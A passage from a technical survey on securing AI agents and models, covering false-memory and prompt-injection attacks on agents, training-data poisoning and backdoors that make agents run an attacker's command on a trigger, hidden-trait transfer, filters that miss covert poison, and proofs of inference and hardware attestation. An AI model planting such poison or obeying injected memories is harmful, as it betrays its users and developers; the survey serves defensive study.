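Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark to compare false memories with ordinary prompt injection. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and placing a trade, and 564 attacks on them. They tested agents built on four models from 2024 and early 2025. They put the same core text either in outside material, with persuasive text around it, or in the agent's memory, with only a neutral introduction.

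False memories worked better than prompt injection on every model. More capable models resisted both attacks better, and prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced reasoning model tested. Warnings in the developer's instructions, including an instruction to ask for confirmation before any payment, made prompt injection much less successful but did much less against false memories. The agent had reason to distrust a web page, but it treated its own history as a record of what its user wanted.

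Further training helped much more. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. The success rate of 121 memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, although only on single-step tasks.

The benchmark puts the false memory straight into the prompt, so it measures what happens after an attacker has planted one. Chu cites another attack, MINJA, which planted false memories through ordinary queries with a success rate of 98.2%. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey follows an attack from one session to a later one. Newer models may well be less likely to rely on false memories than models from early 2025, but these results don't show whether they are.

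### Images and text that a classifier misreads

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of several categories. Most research on fooling classifiers concerns adversarial examples of a particular kind. The researcher starts with an image *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly, and looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the size of the change. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel and ε is small, a person will usually see no difference between the two images. The limit also lets researchers measure or prove specific properties, such as that no change of size ε or less can alter the label of a given image.

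An attacker can take a new photograph instead of making a small change to someone else's image. Suppose the company pays for a delivery once a classifier has judged from a photograph that the goods are undamaged. A supplier with a cracked crate takes 20 photographs from different angles and sends the one in which the crack looks like a shadow. That photograph is not one of the developer's test images plus a small change δ, so a proof about such changes doesn't apply to it.

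Text can also pass format checks and be misread. A classifier that sorts customers' messages may label "Thanks for yet another wonderful delivery" as praise, when an employee who knew that the last three deliveries had gone badly would read it as a complaint.

The photograph is a valid file, and a camera signature could even show that nobody had altered it. The classifier ran exactly as its developer built it, but it did not meet the requirement that the label match what is in the picture. The company would still pay for damaged goods if an honest supplier sent the same photograph by chance.

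### How poisoned examples get into training data

An attacker who poisons training data wants to change the model itself. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, often pairs of a request and a good answer. In federated learning, participants submit changes to a shared model instead of sending in their data, so an attacker can submit a poisoned change.

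Harmful training data can pass the usual filters. A schema for fine-tuning data may require only two strings, a request and an answer, so any such pair passes. A duplicate filter removes copies, but an attacker can write documents that differ from one another. A quality filter favours text that resembles good prose, which an attacker can also write. The important requirement is that the trained model behave as its developer intends. Its behaviour depends on the combined effect of many examples, each of which may be harmless alone.

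Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive the whole process. They considered text that an attacker posts as comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their test comments into stored copies of pages and passed these through the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly published training collection. The chance that a comment ends up in the training data is a product of three probabilities:

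- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
- The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed all the filters.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as their language or general quality. The pass rate was 5.5% for pages with the poison and 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from the poison. The duplicate filter removed nothing further. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed poison that consisted of strange or repetitive text, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

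The estimate comes from a simulation with one set of filters. Real sites may block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page, which would lower the first probability. Developers who keep their filters secret may get quite different results.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. Poisoning a fixed share becomes impractical as training sets grow, since 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

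The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch. Larger models received more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, with extra runs at half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each combination was run three times, giving 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

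The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

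Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple and not very dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

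Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command that gave the attacker control of the machine when a trigger was present.

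With a trigger that occurs in ordinary file names, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models, so a developer who tested only normal behaviour would not have noticed the problem.

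The number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour, so 250 may not be enough to make an agent run an attacker's command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the largest agent then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

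It is also unclear how model size affects what remains after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, at the same share of 0.1%. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the poison raised the share of comparisons that favoured the chosen brand by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 points remained. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it grew with model size. The two studies planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and both used models far smaller than today's leading systems.

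### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A poisoned example does not have to mention the behaviour it teaches. In a July 2025 study of what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on this data.

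*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the training data. The numbers don't mention animals, but a student model trained on such sequences sometimes acquired the teacher's animal preference. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with the openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which suggests that teacher and student had to start from the same model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker who wanted to use the original version of the effect would therefore have to know a lot about the victim's model and perhaps its training method.

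*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a hidden preference to models from a different family. The data consisted of short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The model that wrote the answers had a hidden preference for one of four targets, such as the United Kingdom. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acquired the preference after training on data from Google's Gemma-3.

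This attack requires poisoning a large share of the data. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and in smaller tests success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who take a whole fine-tuning set from somebody else, since a few hundred planted web pages would not be enough.

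### What filters for poisoned data catch

Older filters look for outliers, so they rely on poisoned examples differing measurably from clean ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such filter, called spectral signatures, which examines the internal numbers a trained model computes for each example and removes examples that stand out in an unusual direction. Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger from a model that may already contain a backdoor.

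Draganov and colleagues tested one filter that looked for unusual word frequencies and another in which a language model judged the examples. Both caught 100% of the poisoned examples in a standard backdoor set, where every example contained the same odd word.

On the covert data, neither filter caught more than 6%, even when the judge received a full description of the attack and its target. Both flagged clean data about as often, so they did little better than guessing. After the fully informed judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% after a tenth of the examples were removed at random. Spectral signatures and three related methods also failed.

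Having another model rewrite every answer worked better in some cases. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's answers that named the former US president Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from rewriting marginal, which seems too pessimistic for this case, though 24% would still be a successful attack. They also asked the trained models directly about their preferences. This revealed something odd in every test of the simpler attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model, and it worked much less well when a trigger was needed to bring out the preference.

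*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language model judge could find them. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like normal, relevant training data.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that poisoned text is less predictable than clean text. The poisoned text was more predictable, so with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.80% of the poisoned ones on one task.

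A second filter in that study ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their answers. The researchers measured the filter's performance as the chance that a random poisoned example would score higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a useless filter. The result was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, so almost every poisoned example scored lower than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a defender would have to know in advance whether high or low scores indicated poison, and an attacker who knew which the defender had chosen could try to write poison that scored in the normal range.

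Weak filters give almost no protection against the attack Souly and colleagues describe, because it needs so few documents. If an attacker plants *N* documents and a filter has recall *r*, then *N*(1 − *r*) documents remain. To get 250 documents past a filter with a recall of 2.8%, an attacker has to plant 250 / 0.972, or 258. The number rises to 2,500 at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%. These are illustrations, since the recall figures come from other attacks, but a filter clearly has to catch nearly every planted document to make the attack much harder.

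### The attacks and the five questions

Each kind of attack can get a "yes" to the first four questions about an input and still fail the fifth.

| Kind of input | Well formed? | From the claimed source? | Obeys the stated rule? | Correctly processed? | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in innocent words | Yes | Yes, a real user sent it | Yes, if the rule looks at one request at a time | Yes | No: policy forbids its purpose |
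| Instructions in material to be read | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can write on a genuine page or account | Yes, if no rule limits what outside text can cause | Yes | No: the author has no right to instruct the agent |
| False claim of authority or fact | Yes | Yes, if the account is hijacked | Yes, if no rule demands outside confirmation | Yes | No: the claim is untrue |
| Tool description or skill file | Yes | Yes, the real publisher may be the attacker | Yes, if the rule only covers code | Yes | No: it directs the agent away from the user's task |
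| False entry in memory | Yes | Yes, it comes from the agent's own database | Yes, if the resulting payment is within limits | Yes, including by the blockchain | No: the recorded events never happened |
| Natural image or text that a classifier misreads | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule relies on the classifier's label | Yes | No: the label does not match the content |
| Poisoned training example | Yes | Yes, if the attacker posts under a genuine account | Yes, if the rule covers only duplicates and quality | Yes, training runs as specified | No: the trained model does what the attacker wants |

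## Proofs that a computation ran correctly

In every attack described so far, the system processed its input as its designers intended. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot be sure of this. When it sends the supplier's email to a provider and gets back a payment instruction, it cannot see which model wrote the instruction or whether somebody changed the account number afterwards. Verifiable computation methods address this problem by letting one party check that another computed a stated function correctly, without repeating the whole computation.

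### Completeness and soundness

Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, describe the setting as an exchange between a verifier and a prover. The verifier sends a function f and an input x. The prover returns an output y and a proof π that y = f(x). The verifier then runs a check on the proof that should take much less work than computing f(x). A useful system has two properties:

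- Completeness: if y = f(x) and the prover followed the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with at most a negligible probability, whatever proof a dishonest prover constructs.

"Negligible" here means too small to matter, such as one in 10³⁶. Most practical systems are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, because anyone who could break the underlying cryptography could also forge a proof.

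Neither property concerns harm. Let f be the invoice assistant's model, x the thief's email together with the assistant's instructions, and y the payment to the thief's account. The model does produce y from x, so y = f(x) is true, and completeness requires the verifier to accept a valid proof of it even though the email is fraudulent. Making the proof system faster or more secure would not change this.

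The company could choose a different function, such as one that runs a guardrail on the email before the model sees it. A proof would then show that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail might still miss the fraud.

Woodcock and colleagues contrast verifiable computation with program verification, which compares a program with a separate description of what it should do. Verifiable computation takes f as given and checks only whether the prover carried it out.

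### Freivalds' test

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check such a multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r (a column of *n* numbers), computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

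This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. *Maverick* (2026) states that the amount of computation is proportional to *n*², compared with *n*³ for multiplying A by B in the standard way. For *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications of single numbers instead of 69 billion.

Here is a small case in which the prover has changed one entry of the product from 50 to 51:

```
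A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |        | 43  51 |
```

If the verifier picks each entry of r to be 0 or 1 at random, there are four equally likely vectors.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
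| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why the test catches an error at least half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. If every other entry of r stays fixed, changing the *k*-th from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of Dr by the value of that nonzero entry. The *j*-th entry of Dr therefore cannot be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

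Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of missing a false product to at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The verifier can also do the arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, keeping only remainders after division by *p*, and draw the entries of r from all *p* values. One round then misses an error with probability at most 1/*p*. In either case, the verifier has to choose r after the prover has fixed C, because a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C without being caught.

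A correct C passes for every r, because A(Br) always equals (AB)r, whatever the numbers stand for. If 5 and 7 encoded a word from an honest supplier's email, and 6 and 8 encoded a word from the thief's, the correct product of A and B would pass for both words.

Freivalds' test can be impractical for rented models because the auditor needs A and B to run it, and many providers keep their weights (the numbers a model learned in training) secret (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026).

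### Building a proof of inference

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran inference correctly, meaning that it ran a trained model on an input as claimed, without revealing the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret data involved. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes such a system for transformers, the kind of model behind most chatbots. A transformer turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers.

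The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a single hash, called a Merkle root. To compute it, the provider hashes the weights in small pieces, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any weight would change the root, but nobody can work out the weights from it.

When a request arrives, the provider runs the model and commits to each layer's output. These commitments include random values that hide the outputs. The provider can't later claim that a layer produced something else.

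Next, the provider must express each layer as equations that the numbers must satisfy. The proof system works with whole numbers modulo a prime, so NanoZK scales fractions up and rounds them. At a scale of 2¹⁵, for example, 0.75 becomes 24,576. The layer's additions and multiplications then become equations such as a × b = c. One attention block, the part of a layer that relates words to each other, takes about 8.4 million multiplications for 128 tokens at a width of 256 numbers per token.

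Some steps are neither additions nor multiplications. Softmax, for instance, uses exponentials to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. NanoZK stores 1,024 values of the exponential function, for inputs between −8 and 0, in a public table and approximates the values in between with straight lines. The prover shows that each exponential it used agrees with this table. For a division a/b = c, the prover shows that a = b × c.

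The provider then produces a separate proof for each layer. Each proof shows that the provider knows weights, input values and output values that satisfy the layer's equations, and that the weights match the published root and the values match their commitments. The verifier checks every proof, and checks that neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so the output of layer 5 has to be the input of layer 6. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the provider derives the verifier's random choices from a hash of the commitments it has already made, so it can't know those choices before it has fixed its values.

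Wang bounds the chance of a successful forgery by adding up the probabilities of each way to cheat. A model with 12 layers needs 14 proofs, one for each layer and one each for the input and output steps. To forge any of them, an attacker would have to break the proof system, the commitments or the hash function, each with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The total is at most 42 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁷.

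Other systems extend Freivalds' idea to avoid writing out an equation for every multiplication. They treat the matrices as values of polynomials and test the claimed product at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a false product almost always fails. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for reward models, which score the answers of other models. For models with one to eight billion parameters, the provider needed 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to prove that a score was computed correctly, and an auditor needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check the proof.

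### What proofs of inference cost

Sun, Li and Zhang showed with zkLLM in 2024 that it was possible to prove the computations of a language model with 13 billion parameters. They reported 803 seconds for one proof, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). That paper's own test of the public version of the code took 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers. In 2025, Qu and colleagues introduced zkGPT, which proves the computations of the much smaller GPT-2 on an ordinary processor.

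In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses a single graphics processor (GPU) to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters ran correctly. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token.

| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Effect on the model's output | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
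| zkLLM, GPT-2 size | 15.8 s on a GPU | 126 KB | Perplexity changes by less than 0.5% | Wang |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 size | 21.8 s on a CPU | 101 KB | Perplexity changes by about 0.05–0.5% | Wang |
| NanoZK, GPT-2 Small | About 14 min on a GPU (projected) | 83 KB | Perplexity changes by less than 0.01% | Wang |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on a GPU | 134.8 MiB | Perplexity rises by 8.3% | Solberg |
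| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 111 tokens per second on a GPU | 18.8 MB | Preferred next token differs at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text | Solberg |

The rows are hard to compare because the researchers used different hardware and proved different things. A FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's first choice after a given text, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. NanoZK's time for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) is an estimate, because NanoZK measures complete layers only up to a width of 128, at 94.2 seconds each on a CPU, and GPT-2 Small has a width of 768. NanoZK also estimates that verification at that width would take about six minutes on one processor thread, far longer than running the model. It is therefore mainly useful to a verifier who isn't allowed to have the weights and so can't rerun the model.

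Rounding can cause a problem in larger models that GPT-2 experiments may not reveal. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it. Solberg therefore defines a version of the model that uses only integers and fixed rounding rules, and the provider has to serve that version. Its highest-ranked next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. In Solberg's tests of two other models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. That seems acceptable for many uses, but a company that had tested the original model's resistance to fraudulent emails would have to repeat the test on the integer version.

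Arithmetic modulo a prime can also let a prover cheat if the designer is careless. For example, 3 × 5 equals 1 modulo 7, so a prover could claim that the product is 1 instead of 15. Solberg uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and proves limits on the size of every quantity so that no calculation can wrap around.

Proving a request in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the slowdown of other systems at 10 to 1,000 times. Sable reaches its speed without making its proofs zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. A company could spend a few cents and a minute or two on each invoice, but probably not on every message in a conversation.

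### Hardware attestation

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by using hardware attestation, if its customers trust the chip manufacturer. The chip signs a statement identifying the code that ran in an isolated environment, and the signature can also cover the code's inputs and outputs. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the machine's main operating system never has.

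*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works for a language model. When the isolated environment starts, the processor computes a measurement, in effect a hash, of the software it has loaded and signs it. A chain of certificates connects the signing key to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report. Before sending any data, the customer checks both the signed measurement and the GPU report, and compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved software. If the weights are in a separate file, the measured software must also check their hash, or the provider could load a different model into the approved program.

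The isolated environment runs almost as fast as an ordinary one. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) traces the loss to extra copying of data between protected and unprotected memory, which matters less when the GPU does more computing per transfer.

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and has to trust that nobody can read secrets from side channels such as the chip's timing or power use. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi et al., 2025) counts four published vulnerabilities in 2024 alone that affected SGX, Intel's technology for isolated environments.

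### Re-execution and sampling

A customer who has the weights, the full input and any random numbers that the provider used to pick tokens can check the computation by running the model again. Dallachiesa and colleagues use this as their baseline, which gives complete confidence but doubles the computing. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the customers of a provider with secret weights never have everything needed to do this.

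Re-execution can wait until somebody objects to the output. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) explains the method with a four-step computation. The provider publishes the output and a hash tree over the results of all four steps. A challenger who doubts the output repeats the computation and builds another tree. If the roots differ, each side reveals the two hashes beneath its root. Suppose the hashes for steps 1 and 2 match but those for steps 3 and 4 do not. The two sides then compare their results for step 3, which differ. They agree on the result of step 2, so a judge only has to run step 3 on it to see who is wrong. Each round halves the part in dispute, so a computation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds.

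This works if at least one honest challenger is watching. It is also slow, because challengers must be given time to object, often several days. Honest parties have to get identical results, so differences in floating-point rounding can cause false alarms. Another option is to give the same task to several machines and accept the majority's answer. Woodcock and colleagues warn that this assumes the machines fail independently, but machines in a cloud often use the same hardware and software.

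Sampling further reduces the computation needed for verification by checking only some of the work. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model and sends another hash with each answer to commit to the random numbers and intermediate results it used. An auditor later picks some answers, and the provider has to prove only those. *VeriLLM* (2025) similarly chooses which parts of a computation to inspect only after the machines have committed to their results. A provider who knew the choice in advance could do only the selected work honestly.

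Suppose an auditor checks 3 of a model's 12 layers, chosen at random for each request, and the provider has tampered with one layer. The auditor has a 25% chance of detecting the tampering on a single request and about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) over ten requests. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cuts costs on every request, but gives much less protection against a dishonest employee who alters a single large payment.

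| Method | Extra computing | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | About 10 to 1,000 times the original computation | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Hardware attestation | A loss of 4–8% in throughput on H100 GPUs | The chip manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Full re-execution | One more run | Whoever does the second run |
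| Re-execution after a dispute | Some hashing, plus challengers' runs | At least one honest challenger |
| Random sampling | In proportion to the share checked | That the provider cannot predict the choice |

### Cheating that these methods stop

Song lists ways a provider might save money at its customers' expense. It could run a smaller model than advertised, round the weights more coarsely, skip layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or send a stored answer to a similar question. Most of these would be hard for a customer to notice from the text alone. A sound proof of the full computation rules them out, because each would make y differ from f(x) or require weights that do not match the published root. It also exposes any change to the output after the model produces it.

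The protection depends on what the proof covers. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary inference proof and made six changes to the service around it, such as changing which request the result belonged to. The proof remained valid each time. Their own system rejected all six changes because it ties the proof to an identifier for the request. However, its proof begins after other software has turned the text into numbers, so it would not detect a mistake or fraud in that conversion.

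Song's own system keeps the provider's normal floating-point model and proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation. It allows small rounding differences, and it guarantees detection only when the share of bad computation or wrongly chosen tokens exceeds a threshold. At the default threshold of 50%, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is more than enough to change the account number in a payment message. The customer can lower the threshold to 10%, but this raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

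### Proofs of training

A developer can also prove how it trained a model. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training by the relation M = Train(D), where D is a dataset, Train is a stated training procedure and M is the resulting model. The developer commits to D and M. Completeness means a developer who trained M on D as stated can produce a valid proof. Soundness means anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the procedure yields M. The proof can keep the data and the model secret.

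ZKBoost applies this to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Large language models are much harder, because training repeats an inference-like calculation an enormous number of times and updates the weights after each step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only that the committed weights reach a claimed value of the training objective on public text. Proving this for 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

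A proof that M = Train(D) does not show that the dataset D is clean. If D contains 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the developer can still train on D exactly as stated, and the verifier has to accept the proof. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and excludes attacks in which the developer forges it or chooses it freely. It describes this as the usual assumption in work on proofs of training. Even an authentic dataset can contain text that an attacker planted on the web before the developer collected it.

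*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that the committed model was trained on the committed data. An auditor can then request the output of any function of that model and data, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. The function could be a filter for poisoned examples. The developer would have to report the filter's output honestly, but the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested missed almost all covert poison. A commitment is probably more useful once somebody has identified particular poisoned documents, because an auditor could then ask whether the training data included them.

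### A proof for the invoice payment

Suppose the company requires a proof of inference with every payment instruction. The thief's email arrives from the supplier's mailbox. The company sends it to the provider with the clerk's request. The model writes an instruction to pay the thief's account, and the provider attaches a proof. The company's software checks the proof against the published root, the text the company sent and the instruction it received, and accepts the proof.

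In Kim and colleagues' notation, the proof has added to Φ(A) the assertion that the committed model produced this instruction from this text. The assertion is true, but it would also be true if the supplier had really changed banks, so it does not help establish the missing requirement that the supplier asked for the change.

If an employee of the provider had instead changed the account number after the model had processed an honest supplier's invoice, the instruction would no longer be the model's output, and no valid proof would exist for it, except with negligible probability. Checking the proof would also protect the company if the provider had secretly switched to a cheaper model that was easier to deceive.

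Attestation would not catch the thief's email either. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, note that a program in an attested environment can still carry out a series of actions that nobody authorised. The hardware would sign a true statement that the approved assistant had run, even if the email had led it to pay the thief.

If the assistant fetches its own email, the proof may establish even less. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return, and a mailbox is such a tool. A dishonest provider could invent an email from the supplier, give it to the model and produce a valid proof for the resulting payment. The company can prevent this by supplying the email itself or by requiring the mail server's signature on it, but neither measure would catch the thief's email, which really did come from the supplier's mailbox.

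The proof would help after the theft if the company blamed the provider for the lost money. The provider could use it to show that the agreed model had received the email and that the payment instruction was the model's unaltered output. The company would then know to look for the cause in the supplier's mailbox and in the permissions it had given the assistant.

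## Rules, signatures and proofs about the input

A prover can show that y = f(x) for any input x, including the thief's email. The same proof can also cover a condition on the input. Let P be an input predicate, a precisely stated rule that a program can evaluate, with P(x) = 1 if x satisfies the rule and P(x) = 0 if it does not. The prover then shows that

y = f(x) and P(x) = 1

Soundness now applies to both parts, so a prover whose input breaks the rule has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns that x satisfies P without seeing x.

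Such a proof is only as useful as P. If P is "the amount is below 10,000 euros", a valid proof guarantees that the payment is below that limit, but the money could still go to a thief. Designers have tried numeric limits, tests of origin and trained detectors as P.

### Proving that a secret update is small

Numeric limits matter most in federated learning. Suppose 100 companies want to train a shared model to recognise fraudulent invoices without showing each other their mail. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Each company trains it on its own invoices and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

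An update can reveal information about the data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation. Each company adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel out in the total. For example, three companies with updates of 2, 3 and 4 could use the masks 5, −1 and −4 and send 7, 2 and 0. The server can recover only the total, 9. But if the second company's update were 1,000 instead of 3, the server could not identify which company sent it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop adversarial updates.

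With a zero-knowledge proof, the server can check a hidden update against a rule. The usual rule limits the update's size, or norm:

‖u‖₂ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … ) ≤ B

If the bound B is 1 and an update has only two numbers, 0.6 and −0.5, the company multiplies both by 10 to get whole numbers, so the sum of their squares must be at most 100. It commits to 6 and −5, to their squares 36 and 25, and to the remainder, 100 − 61 = 39. It proves that the squares are correct and that 36 + 25 + 39 = 100.

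It must also prove that the remainder is not negative, so it writes 39 with seven binary digits, 0100111, and proves that each digit *b* satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. If the update were 6 and −9, the remainder would be −17. In arithmetic modulo a large prime, −17 is a huge number that does not fit into seven binary digits, so the proof would fail. A real system also limits each entry so that the squares cannot wrap around.

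### From Prio to Armadillo

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh developed proofs of this kind for private statistics in a 2017 system called Prio. A client splits its secret into shares and sends one to each of several servers. For example, it could split 6 into 41 and 66, which add up to 6 modulo 101. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The client also sends shares of a proof that the secret satisfies a public rule made up of additions and multiplications. The proof combines all *M* multiplications into polynomials, which the servers test at one random point. If the secret breaks the rule, the servers accept it with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the arithmetic allows.

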